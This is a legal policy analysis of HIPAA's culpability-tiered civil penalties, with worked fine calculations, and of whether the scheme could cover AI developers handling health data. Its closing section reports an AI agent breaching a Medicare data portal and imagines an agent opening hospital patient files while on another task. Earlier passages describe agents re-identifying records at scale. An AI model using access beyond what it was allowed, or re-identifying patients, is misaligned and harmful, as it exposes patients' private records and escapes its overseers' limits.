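# Penalizing AI developers for misuse of health data: HIPAA's graded civil penalties as a model

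## HIPAA, its enforcer, and the AI companies outside it

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, is the main US federal law on the privacy of medical records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has written rules under the act on privacy, security and the reporting of data breaches. These rules limit what hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors may do with patients' information. An office inside HHS can fine those who break the rules, and the fine rises with the violator's degree of blame. Patients cannot sue under the act.

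Companies that build and run AI models now also hold a great deal of health data, some of it copied directly from hospital records, and HIPAA mostly does not cover them. One way to fill that gap is to extend HIPAA's penalties to companies outside the law, as the US Senate bill S. 3097 proposes. But Congress designed those penalties for hospitals and insurers, so they may not suit companies that train models.

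### Whom HIPAA binds and what it protects

Congress applied HIPAA to health plans, health care clearinghouses and certain health care providers. HHS calls these covered entities. Health plans include private insurers, Medicare and Medicaid. Clearinghouses convert billing data from one format to another. A provider is covered only if it sends health information electronically in a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim, so a therapist who takes cash and never files a claim may be outside the act.

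Covered entities hand much of their paperwork to contractors, and a contractor that handles patient data for a covered entity is a business associate. *Are You a Covered Entity?*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists examples such as an administrator that processes claims for a health plan and a consultant that performs utilization reviews for a hospital. The covered entity must sign a written contract with each business associate that sets out the work and requires the contractor to comply with HIPAA.

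These parties must safeguard protected health information, which is identifiable health data that a covered entity or business associate holds. The statute's underlying definition covers information about a person's past, present or future health, care, or payment for care, if it identifies the person or there is a reasonable basis to believe it could be used to identify them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* explains that protection depends on who holds the data. A cholesterol reading in a hospital's database has federal protection, while the same reading typed into a fitness app generally has none.

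Data can also lose HIPAA protection without changing hands, if the holder de-identifies it in one of two ways. The holder can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, provided it does not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The holder may then sell the data, or train a model on it, without asking the patients. The standard depends on de-identified records staying anonymous, which AI makes somewhat less certain. SAN's *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret*, a 2026 news report, describes buyers legally acquiring such records and then using AI tools to identify the patients.

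### The Office for Civil Rights and its fines

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) in HHS enforces HIPAA. It investigates patients' complaints and the breach reports that covered entities must file, and it can open reviews on its own. Most of its cases end with advice, voluntary correction or a settlement. When they do not, OCR can impose a civil money penalty, a fine that does not require a criminal conviction. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department. A person who knowingly obtains or discloses identifiable health information in violation of the act faces up to ten years in prison if the aim was to sell it or use it for commercial gain.

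A patient whose records a hospital has leaked can complain to OCR but cannot sue the hospital for violating HIPAA. Congress did not include a private right of action in the act, meaning a statutory right for harmed individuals to sue the violator. Some patients sue under state law instead. Under HIPAA, public authorities decide whether to pursue a violator, and any civil money penalty goes to the government.

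### From a flat fine to a graded one, 1996 to 2013

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 mainly to help people keep their health insurance when they changed jobs and to have doctors and insurers exchange bills electronically in standard formats. Privacy was a secondary concern, but electronic billing would move a lot of sensitive information around, so the act required HHS to recommend privacy standards within a year and gave Congress three years to legislate on them. When Congress missed the deadline, the job fell to HHS, which issued the Privacy Rule in December 2000.

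HIPAA originally capped fines at $100 for each violation and $25,000 a year for violations of the same requirement. HHS could not fine a party that did not know of the violation and would not have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence, meaning the care expected of a party trying to meet a legal duty. It also could not fine a party that had reasonable cause for the failure and corrected it within 30 days, unless the failure came from willful neglect, meaning conscious, intentional failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty. Any other party faced the same maximum fine, however much it was to blame. A slightly careless clinic and an insurer that had ignored the law for years both risked at most $25,000 a year for each requirement they broke, a small sum for a large insurer.

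In 2009, Congress replaced HIPAA's flat fine with four penalty tiers based on culpability, through the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act. The lowest tier covers violations that the party could not reasonably have known about, which had previously been excused, and the highest covers willful neglect that the party failed to correct. The act also raised the maximum annual penalty to $1.5 million. It paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, so the amount of data at risk was about to grow.

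HITECH also made the contractors known as business associates liable to the government. Until then, a business associate that mishandled records answered only to the covered entity, for breach of contract, and OCR could not fine it. HHS put the change into effect in a 2013 regulation, usually called the Omnibus Rule, which extended the same liability to their subcontractors. As a result, OCR can now fine a software company that has never treated a patient. Some AI companies are already subject to these fines, though only for part of their business.

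### How a record leaves HIPAA

In January 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group of ChatGPT users a separate health section where they could connect their medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* named b.well, a health data network, as the partner that fetches records from US providers. On July 23 the company opened the feature to adults in the United States on free and paid plans. Users can now link Apple Health, records from supported hospital systems, and accounts at the primary care chain One Medical and the lab-testing company Function Health.

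OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Among early users, the company said, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated section, so the July version lets ChatGPT draw on linked records in any conversation, with the user's permission. For example, a recorded nut allergy can shape the answer when a user asks for a restaurant. *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 19 announcement that the feature was coming to Android, desktop computers and its personal AI agents, with preventive-care reminders that arrive without the user asking.

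Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, explained in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (July 2026) that HIPAA governs a record while a hospital holds it, but typically does not govern a chatbot that the patient gives a copy to. *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen, 2026), an earlier piece for doctors, lists privacy violations and discrimination among the risks of uploading whole records to language models.

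HHS takes the same view of health apps in general. Its *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual's request* covers the case of a patient who directs a hospital to send records to an app. If the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, HIPAA stops protecting the records once the app receives them. The hospital is not liable for what the app does next, as long as the patient chose the app and the app does not work on the hospital's behalf. If the app later leaks or sells the records, OCR has nobody to fine. A 2020 court decision, Ciox Health v. Azar, narrowed patients' right to have records sent to third parties but did not bring apps under HIPAA. HHS's *The access right, health apps, & APIs* remains in effect only where it agrees with that decision.

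Another federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, encourages this movement by penalizing "information blocking", the practice of keeping electronic health information from people entitled to it. Patients can therefore move their records more easily, and each transfer to a consumer app puts a copy outside HIPAA.

### The same company as a hospital's contractor

HIPAA does not apply to AI companies' consumer products, but it can apply when the same companies sell to hospitals. News coverage often treats these companies as wholly exempt. The Associated Press, for example, reported in an article in the Sentinel Colorado that HIPAA does not apply to companies that design chatbots.

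OpenAI announced in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) that hospitals could link its hospital product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to their electronic health records (EHR) in Epic, a widely used records system. A doctor can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers from the chart. Launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital. For this product, OpenAI signs a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires. A contributor to MedCity News (2026) pointed out that once OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic signs such an agreement, OCR can investigate the company and impose penalties.

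A business associate agreement allows a vendor to handle protected health information for a provider but does not widen the uses that HIPAA permits, according to the law firm Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA*. Even with an agreement, a doctor who pastes a patient's entire record into a chatbot to draft one letter has probably disclosed more than the task requires.

OpenAI's terms treat its business and consumer products differently. Its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which covers its API and its Enterprise and Edu plans, forbids customers to enter protected health information without a signed agreement and excludes the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It also makes the customer "solely liable" for HIPAA breaches that result from leaving certain features switched on, including the chatbot's memory. That clause determines who pays between OpenAI and the customer, but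 it does not stop OCR from fining OpenAI for its own violations. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* states that the consumer feature "does not offer a Business Associate Agreement" and directs hospitals and clinicians to other products.

Suppose a nurse uses ChatGPT for Healthcare to summarize a woman's lab results. OpenAI holds those results as a business associate, and OCR can fine it for misusing them. If the woman links the same results to her own ChatGPT account that evening, OpenAI holds a second copy, for which it owes her nothing under HIPAA. Anthropic also offers both kinds of product. The law firm Hooper Lundy noted in January 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health Focused Version of Consumer LLMs*, that Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare puts consumer and enterprise tools on a single platform.

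### Training, deployment and memorization

An AI company can use a medical record to train a model or to respond to a user once the model is deployed. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts large amounts of text well. A record that a user links during deployment becomes part of the model's input for one conversation and does not change the parameters. Training can have a more lasting effect, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training text so exactly that someone with the right prompt can extract them. A patient's details could then reach a stranger long after the company had deleted the original file.

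OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on linked records, or on conversations that use them, regardless of the user's training setting. That setting still applies to other conversations, so someone who describes a diagnosis in a chat with no records linked may be supplying training data. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Healthcare Brew that chatbot companies by default train on what consumers give them, and that there is "very little transparency" about what happens to it.

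Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time. OpenAI has already loosened one default. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked for permission before using linked records unless the user chose otherwise. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to the looser "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI has not changed its promise about training.

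Geoghegan's point needs one qualification, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can sue companies that mislead customers about privacy. It has brought cases against more than half a dozen telehealth companies in recent years, according to *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. They include BetterHelp and GoodRx, which regulators accused of sharing users' health data with platforms such as Meta and Google without permission. But a deception case depends on what the company told its customers, so the agency has less to enforce when a company promises less. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said in the same report, "There isn't a clear federal law saying: 'Don't do this.'"

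### The design question

A legislator or regulator might want that law for AI to work like HIPAA, with fines that rise with blame and public authorities in charge of enforcement. How much of HIPAA's scheme can the new law copy when the violator is a model developer, a company that trains an AI model, whether or not it also offers the model to users? The question concerns what developers do with health data. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is a separate problem, already before the courts. Austria describes the case of Scott Winters, a former pastor who sued OpenAI in July 2026 over what ChatGPT told him about his symptoms before a pulmonary embolism.

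Each choice in drafting the law depends on the ones before it. The drafter must first decide which companies and conduct the law covers, since nobody can judge how blameworthy a developer was without knowing what duty it broke. The next step is to grade the developer's knowledge, which is awkward when a company has collected so much text that no employee has read most of it. The drafter must then define a single violation, set the penalty for it, and say what it means to correct a fault when the data may survive inside a trained model. Finally, the drafter must choose which authority enforces the law and whether people whose records a company misused may also sue.

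## How HIPAA calculates a penalty

HHS sets HIPAA fines by a fixed procedure. eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* (45 CFR part 160, subpart D) contains the rules. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) first decides who is responsible for a violation and how much that party was to blame, which determines the range of fines for each violation. It then multiplies the fine per violation by the number of violations and applies an annual cap. Other provisions can reduce the result or rule out a fine.

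Few cases reach this calculation, since most end informally or in a settlement. In a settlement, the party promises corrective steps, usually reports to HHS for three years, and may also pay. *Resolution Agreements*, HHS's list of enforcement cases, shows eight imposed penalties between April 2024 and March 2025, the largest $1.5 million. Settlements can be much larger. The health insurer Anthem paid $16 million in 2018 after what was then the largest health data breach on record. The calculation still matters in a settlement, because both sides can estimate what OCR could impose if talks failed.

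### Who is liable

If several covered entities or business associates are responsible for the same violation, OCR fines each one.

A party is also liable for what its agents do within the scope of their work for it. A hospital's agents include its employees and can include its business associates, and a business associate is liable for its subcontractors in the same way. Under federal common law, whether a contractor is an agent usually depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to control how the contractor does the work. A hospital that gives a billing company daily instructions therefore takes on more risk than one that buys a finished service.

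A hospital remains responsible for its own duties when it hands them to a contractor. The law firm Saul Ewing's *OCR Imposes $200,000 Civil Money Penalty Against HIPAA-Covered Entity* describes a 2025 case in which Oregon Health & Science University relied on a business associate to answer a request for a patient's records. The university provided some of the records in April 2019 and the rest in August 2021, and OCR fined it $200,000.

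### The four tiers

HHS sorts violations into culpability tiers using the terms reasonable diligence, willful neglect and reasonable cause. Reasonable diligence is the "business care and prudence" expected in similar circumstances. Willful neglect can be deliberate or reckless. Reasonable cause applies when a party knew that an act or omission was a violation, or would have known with reasonable diligence, but did not act with willful neglect.

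In practice, the "reasonable cause" tier covers ordinary carelessness, so the name is a little misleading, since it sounds like a good excuse. The tier can even cover a party that knew it was breaking a rule. For example, a hospital that suddenly receives many requests for records might miss the legal deadline while it works through them. The hospital knows it is late, but it is not neglecting its duty.

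The table shows the current amounts from eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. The annual cap is the most HHS may charge one party for violations of the same provision in one calendar year. The last column shows the lower caps that HHS announced in 2019, adjusted for inflation, so those figures are approximate.

| Culpability tier | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Annual cap in the regulation | Annual cap under the 2019 notice |
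|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $36,505 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $146,053 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $365,052 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

Congress requires federal agencies to raise their penalties each year in line with consumer prices. HHS made the latest increase on January 28, 2026, multiplying each amount by 1.02598 (*Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*, HHS, 2026). The new amounts apply to any penalty that OCR assesses on or after that date for a violation that took place on or after November 2, 2015, so a hospital can be charged the 2026 amount for a 2021 violation.

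That increase was the overdue adjustment for 2025, and there will be none for 2026. By law, agencies must base the adjustment on the consumer price index for the previous October, but the government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing that month's index. In April, Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), a memo from the White House budget director, directed agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. The insurance data company Verisk noted that the memo gave no date for the next adjustment.

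### The 2019 notice

The table has two sets of caps because HHS changed its interpretation of the 2009 HITECH Act. In the Act, Congress listed four amounts, each made up of a penalty per violation and an annual cap: $100 with a cap of $25,000, $1,000 with a cap of $100,000, $10,000 with a cap of $250,000, and $50,000 with a cap of $1.5 million. For each of the first three tiers, Congress told HHS to charge at least that tier's own amount but no more than the highest one. A violation due to reasonable cause therefore seemed to have two annual caps, $100,000 and $1.5 million.

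HHS at first applied the higher cap to all four tiers, setting it at $1.5 million in October 2009. It called this "the most logical reading" of the law and consistent with Congress's wish to strengthen enforcement. Some commenters objected that this made the three lower caps meaningless, and that a scheme based on blame should not have the same maximum for everyone. HHS kept its reading when it finalized the rule in 2013.

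HHS changed its interpretation in April 2019. Its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019) reported that the department's lawyers had concluded that the better reading of the statute gave each tier its own annual cap. HHS did not change the penalty range for each violation, so the maximum for a single violation in the lowest tier was still $50,000, twice that tier's new annual cap of $25,000.

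*HIPAA Penalties Reduced*, from the privacy training company TeachPrivacy's blog, called the notice "a drastic reduction in HIPAA fines". *OCR Corrects Misinterpretation of HIPAA Annual Penalty Limits*, from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, treated it as the correction of an error. Both descriptions are fair. The notice cut OCR's maximum annual penalty by 98% in the first tier and 93% in the second. But the earlier reading left three of Congress's four caps with no effect, and it is hard to see why Congress would have written caps that did nothing. Legislators can avoid this dispute by stating one annual cap for each tier.

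The notice still appears to be in effect. HHS made it "effective indefinitely" and said it expected to revise the regulation to match, but in August 2026 the regulation still had a $1.5 million cap for every tier, before inflation. The inflation table gives all four tiers the same cap, which Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026), an article from a benefits consultancy, called curious. OCR has nevertheless followed the notice in its cases. For example, OCR cited it in a September 2024 penalty notice to the eyewear company Warby Parker and imposed the $1.5 million fine that December. HHS stated that the notice creates no legal rights, so it could probably return to the higher caps without amending the regulation.

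It is less clear whether OCR adjusts the lower caps for inflation. HHS said in 2019 that it would adjust them, but in its 2024 cases OCR used an inflation-adjusted penalty per violation and an unadjusted $100,000 annual cap for reasonable cause. If it still does this, the first three caps remain at $25,000, $100,000 and $250,000.

### Counting the violations

The penalty in the table is for one violation, so the total depends on how many violations OCR counts. Under section 160.406, that number depends on what the violated rule required. If the rule protects particular people, as the ban on improper disclosure does, OCR counts one violation for each person affected. If a party fails to meet a continuous requirement, such as keeping an adequate analysis of its security risks, each day is a separate violation. If a general rule and a more specific one in the same subpart impose the same requirement,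 OCR can impose a penalty under only one of them.

The penalty against Children's Hospital Colorado shows how the two methods work together. In April 2020 intruders got into three staff email accounts that held information about 10,840 people. They got into two of the accounts because employees approved login requests they had not made. OCR also found that the hospital had not given privacy training to 6,666 members of its workforce, over half of them nursing students, and had not completed an adequate risk analysis until February 2021. In its June 2024 penalty notice, OCR put all three violations in the reasonable cause tier, where the minimum was then $1,379.

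For the disclosure, OCR multiplied 10,840 people by $1,379 to get $14,948,360, which the annual cap reduced to $100,000. OCR counted the missing training by the day, and 172 days came to $237,188, which the cap also reduced to $100,000. The missing risk analysis spanned four calendar years. OCR charged $100,000 for each of the first three and $48,265 for the 35 days in 2021. The total was $548,265. Without the caps, it would have been about $16.5 million.

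At $1,379 a person, 73 people were enough to reach the cap for the disclosure. The other 10,767 added nothing to the fine.

A much smaller organization paid more than twice as much in the same year. Gulf Coast Pain Consultants, a medical practice with 126 employees, did not close a contractor's account after the contractor stopped working there in August 2018. According to the penalty notice, the contractor opened the records of about 34,310 patients over the following months. OCR charged the practice for four missing safeguards rather than for the disclosure, and counted each missing safeguard by the day. The four included a risk analysis and a procedure for ending the access of people who leave.

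The missing risk analysis cost $500,000, because the failure ran through five calendar years and reached the $100,000 cap in each. The other three failures each ran through three calendar years and cost $300,000, bringing the total to $1.4 million. Each provision has its own cap, which resets every January. A HIPAA fine therefore depends mainly on how many provisions a party violates and for how many years, and much less on the number of patients.

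### Adjusting the amount

OCR has discretion to set the penalty between the minimum and the maximum, and section 160.408 lists the factors it must consider. The first is the nature and extent of the violation, including how many people it affected and how long it lasted. The second is the resulting harm, which can be physical, financial or reputational, or can involve making it harder for someone to get care. OCR also considers the party's compliance record, its financial condition and anything else "as justice may require". Any of these factors can raise or lower the penalty.

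In the Colorado and Gulf Coast cases, OCR considered every factor and decided that none should change the amount. It had no evidence that either violation had harmed anyone, but it attributed this to luck and gave neither party credit. It also gave no credit for a clean record, because the absence of earlier investigations did not prove that either party had been complying. The factors could not have raised these fines much anyway, since the minimum penalty per violation had already brought almost every charge to its cap.

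A small practice's financial condition can make a large difference to its penalty. Saul Ewing's *A “Scary” OCR CMP Imposed Upon a Solo Dental Practice* covers Gums Dental Care's failure to give a patient timely access to records. OCR classed the failure as willful neglect lasting from August 2019 to March 2022, which carried a penalty of $63,973 a day. It reduced the total to $70,000 because the maximum penalty would probably have affected the dentist's ability to treat patients and because of the possible impact of the pandemic. The dentist had refused to cooperate with OCR's questions about the practice's finances.

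Congress added another reduction in 2021, in section 13412 of the HITECH Act. OCR must consider whether a party has had recognized security practices for at least the previous 12 months. These include methods based on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Gulf Coast proved that it had such practices by the time OCR proposed the fine, and OCR reduced the $1.4 million to $1.19 million, a cut of 15%. Gulf Coast received the reduction for what it was doing in 2023 and 2024, years after the contractor had opened the records. Children's Hospital Colorado asked for the same credit but could not show that it qualified.

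HHS can also waive all or part of a fine if payment would be excessive relative to the violation, but only where there was no willful neglect. OCR found no grounds for a waiver in either the Colorado or the Gulf Coast case because neither party had offered evidence that the fine was excessive. HHS can still settle any case for any amount.

### When HHS cannot impose a fine

Ignorance was a complete defense until February 2009. Now it only lowers the price, to a minimum of $145 for each violation.

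The change is smaller than it sounds because Congress kept a second defense. Under section 160.410, HHS cannot fine a party if the violation was not due to willful neglect and the party corrected it within 30 days. The party has to prove both points. The 30 days start when the party first knew of the violation, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a hospital cannot delay the start by failing to check its systems. HHS can allow more time if the nature and extent of the failure to comply justify it.

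A party that could not have known of a violation pays nothing if it corrects the fault within 30 days of finding out, as was the case before 2009. The $145 minimum applies only if it takes longer. A careless party in the reasonable cause tier gets the same 30 days. For willful neglect, prompt correction only reduces the fine.

OCR also cannot fine a party for an act that has already led to a criminal penalty under HIPAA. Other civil penalties, such as those under state law, can be added to a HIPAA fine.

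HHS has six years from the date of a violation to begin a case by sending a notice of the proposed fine. The party then has 90 days to ask for a hearing. OCR sent its notice to Children's Hospital Colorado on June 11, 2024, so it could count violations only from June 11, 2018. The hospital's records showed untrained staff as far back as 2013, but the earlier years did not add to the fine. An email break-in in July 2017, which exposed the information of 3,370 children, was also too old to count.

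### Example: 500 records sent to the wrong vendor

Suppose a hospital sends the records of 500 patients to a vendor that has no right to see them. The hospital has broken one rule, the ban on improper disclosure, in a single calendar year. OCR counts 500 violations, one for each patient. HHS's enforcement list includes a similar case from 2018, in which a Florida physicians' group shared patient data with an unknown vendor without a business associate agreement.

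The tier depends on how the mistake happened. Here are four versions of the same event:

- The intended vendor gave the hospital a wrong address. The hospital checked it with the vendor, who confirmed it. The hospital did not know that it was making an improper disclosure and could not have found out with reasonable diligence.
- A clerk picked the wrong name from a list, and a routine check would have caught the error. This is reasonable cause.
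- Managers had known for months that staff were sending files without checking the recipient, and had ignored it. This is willful neglect. When the error came to light, the hospital had the vendor delete the files and started checking recipients, all within 30 days.
- Managers had ignored the same problem, and they also did nothing after the error came to light.

The next table shows the penalty for each version at the minimum amount per patient, first with the regulation's annual cap and then with the caps from the 2019 notice, adjusted for inflation.

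| Version | 500 × the minimum | Fine under the regulation's cap | Fine under the 2019 notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not have known | $72,500 | $72,500 | $36,505 |
| Reasonable cause | $730,500 | $730,500 | $146,053 |
| Willful neglect, corrected | $7,301,000 | $2,190,294 | $365,052 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | $36,505,500 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

If OCR leaves the lower caps unadjusted, as it did in 2024, the first three fines in the last column fall to $25,000, $100,000 and $250,000.

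The fines in the first two rows assume that the hospital took more than 30 days to correct the mistake. If it had acted within 30 days, it would owe nothing in either case. In the third row, the hospital corrected the mistake in time but still owes $365,052 because its managers had ignored the problem beforehand. In the fourth row, it did nothing afterwards and owes $1.8 million more.

Under the 2019 notice, the 500 patients bring the fine to the annual cap in every tier, even at the minimum fine per patient. That minimum reaches the cap at about 250 patients in the first tier, 100 in the second, 25 where the hospital corrected its willful neglect, and 30 where it did not. Above those numbers, the fine stops rising, so the hospital would pay the same for 50,000 patients as for 500.

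The hospital's total is likely to be higher than the table suggests, because an investigation that starts with one mistake often uncovers others. Suppose OCR finds that the hospital in the second version also had no adequate risk analysis from July 2024 to June 2026. This two-year failure spans three calendar years, and at $1,461 a day it reaches the cap in each. It would add $438,159, three times the penalty for the disclosure, and bring the hospital's total to $584,212.

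## Deciding which developers and which conduct to cover

OCR can fine a company under HIPAA only if the company is a covered entity or a business associate. Model developers are neither for most of their work, so a law that copied both HIPAA's penalty tiers and its list of covered parties would apply to few developers.

Different laws apply to developers depending on how they get health data. A developer may work for a hospital, receive records from people who use its chatbot, buy de-identified records, or collect text that happens to contain health details. It may also run an AI agent that gets into a hospital's computers without permission.

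### Working for a hospital

A developer that adapts its model to a hospital's charts so that the model can draft discharge summaries would almost certainly be the hospital's business associate. HHS counts data analysis and quality assurance among the jobs that give a contractor this status. Because the status depends on the work, the developer would have it even if the hospital forgot to have it sign an agreement.

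A business associate may use patients' records only as its contract and the privacy rule allow. It may combine records from several client hospitals to produce analyses for them, such as a comparison of their infection rates. But if it trains a general model to sell to other customers, it is working for itself and would normally need each patient's written authorization. OCR can fine a developer that doesn't get this authorization.

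A contractor can legally avoid the restriction if the hospital lets it de-identify the records. It may then train any model on the de-identified copy, but HIPAA still applies to the original charts.

### Royal Free and DeepMind

A British case shows what can happen when the law puts the whole duty on the hospital. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that applied a standard National Health Service formula to blood test results to warn doctors of acute kidney injury. The app did not use machine learning.

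In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. The hospital had not told patients enough about how it was using their records, and had not shown that it needed so many records to test an app. The regulator had the hospital sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, but did not fine it.

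The regulator made no finding against DeepMind. Under the 1998 act, the duties fell on the "data controller", the party that decided why and how to process the data. The regulator treated the Royal Free as the controller and DeepMind as a "processor" following the hospital's instructions. Critics of the deal argued that DeepMind had done more than follow instructions, which would have made it jointly responsible. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data.

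The outcome was largely due to the statute, which put no direct duties on processors. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gave them some. In the United States, DeepMind would have been a business associate, and OCR could have investigated it along with the hospital. HIPAA is therefore stricter on contractors than the British law in force in 2017. HIPAA's weakness is its coverage of developers that do not work for a hospital.

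### Running a consumer chatbot

When a patient links her records to a chatbot, HIPAA stops protecting that copy, but some other laws still apply. The FTC can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. An app falls under that rule if it can draw a person's health information from several sources and the person controls the record. A chatbot that links to hospital portals and Apple Health seems to qualify.

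The FTC counts sharing data without the user's permission as a breach, even if no hacker is involved. It applied this definition to GoodRx, which runs a drug discount app. *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an analysis by the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu for the Petrie-Flom Center, puts the 2023 fine at $1.5 million.

State law can go further, though most states have no law like Washington's My Health My Data Act, which requires a company to get consent before it collects health data for any purpose beyond the service the consumer asked for. If someone asks a chatbot about a rash, the company would probably need separate consent to train its next model on that conversation, because training is not part of the service the person asked for.

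Hospitals will soon send more records to apps. HHS updated the Privacy Rule in November 2026, and Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that patients will get their records faster. OCR Director Paula Stannard said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination.

The rule appears to complete a proposal that HHS published in January 2021. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a law firm's preview of the department's plans, listed the main proposed changes as shorter deadlines for hospitals, limits on fees and easier sharing for care coordination. In 2021 HHS wanted to cut the time a hospital has to answer a request from 30 days to 15. It also wanted to let patients have their records sent to a "personal health application", an app that the patient controls.

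The new rule governs the hospital that sends the record, so OCR still cannot fine the app company that receives it.

### Buying de-identified records

A developer that buys de-identified records has no duties under HIPAA. The seller must remove identifying details from the records properly, but HIPAA does not require it to make the buyer promise not to re-identify patients. HIPAA protects a record again if a hospital re-identifies it, but not if the buyer does, even though the buyer then holds a named person's medical history.

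California's privacy law closes part of this gap. It prohibits re-identifying de-identified patient records, with some exceptions, and requires contracts for their sale to include the same ban. Elsewhere, the buyer's duties depend mostly on its contract.

Removing names does not always hide a patient's identity. In the 1990s Massachusetts released hospital data on state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and compared it with the hospital data by birth date, sex and ZIP code. Only one record matched the governor, William Weld. HHS later wrote its list of 18 identifiers with such matches in mind, so a seller who follows the list must delete the full birth date and may keep at most the first three digits of the ZIP code.

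That list works fairly well against simple matching. In a test for HHS's health technology office, researchers compared about 15,000 records that met HIPAA's de-identification standard with commercial data on named consumers, and correctly identified two people.

The test is weaker evidence of what a language model can do. The researchers compared a few columns of data, such as age and region, while a doctor's note may describe a patient's job, family, accident and rare disease in prose. Those details may not be on HIPAA's list. Suppose a note describes a retired ferry pilot who lost a hand in a 2019 winch accident and later had twin granddaughters. A model with web search could look for a news story about the accident, then an obituary or a social media page that mentions the twins. An investigator could do the same, but few would spend days on one anonymous record, while an AI agent can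 run such searches cheaply for thousands of records.

Models can also infer facts a person never meant to reveal. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich gave several language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and had them guess details such as age, sex and home town. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The test did not involve medical records, and guessing someone's town is easier than finding their name, but each correct guess reduces the number of people a medical record could describe.

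A large developer may also already hold the data needed to match health records to people. In Dinerstein v. Google, a patient of the University of Chicago's medical center complained that the university had given Google several years of records to build predictive models. The records omitted names but included treatment dates. The patient argued that Google could identify people by comparing those dates with location data from their phones. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2023, partly because the patient did not allege that Google had tried to identify anyone. Google had also promised in its contract not to try.

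HIPAA's test for de-identification applies when the seller releases the data. A seller who removes the identifiers on HIPAA's list need not consider what the buyer already holds. An expert who assesses the data instead should consider what other information a recipient could reasonably obtain. The rule sets no expiry date for the expert's finding, although some experts set one themselves. Records that an expert cleared in 2018 may be much easier to identify now.

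### Scraping and licensing

Developers train large models on huge collections of web pages, some of which contain health details. People describe their symptoms on forums, relatives raise money for surgery, and hackers post stolen hospital files. HIPAA does not apply to a developer that copies these pages. A hospital may face a fine when hackers steal its files, but a developer that trains on those files does not, even if its model can later reproduce parts of the text.

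State health privacy laws often exclude public information. Washington's act excludes information that the company reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made available to the general public. The act would usually not cover a post on an open forum, but it would cover a stolen hospital file. Developers who scrape billions of pages rarely check which kind of information they have collected. The GDPR has a similar exception for health data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the rest of the regulation still applies to that data.

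Licensed data raises a different problem, since the developer gets it from someone who knows what it contains. A hospital normally needs patients' written authorization to sell identifiable records, but it can share them for research without asking the patients if an ethics or privacy board approves a waiver. Receiving the records does not make the researcher a business associate, so OCR may have no power to fine a developer that holds identifiable records for a research project with a hospital. The board's conditions and the developer's contract with the hospital still apply.

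### Entering without an invitation

An AI agent can also obtain records that nobody gave it, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. If an agent in the United States finds a weak login while working on another task and opens a hospital's patient files, the hospital must report the breach to the patients and HHS. OCR may fine the hospital for the weak login, but it cannot fine the agent's developer because the developer is neither a covered entity nor a business associate.

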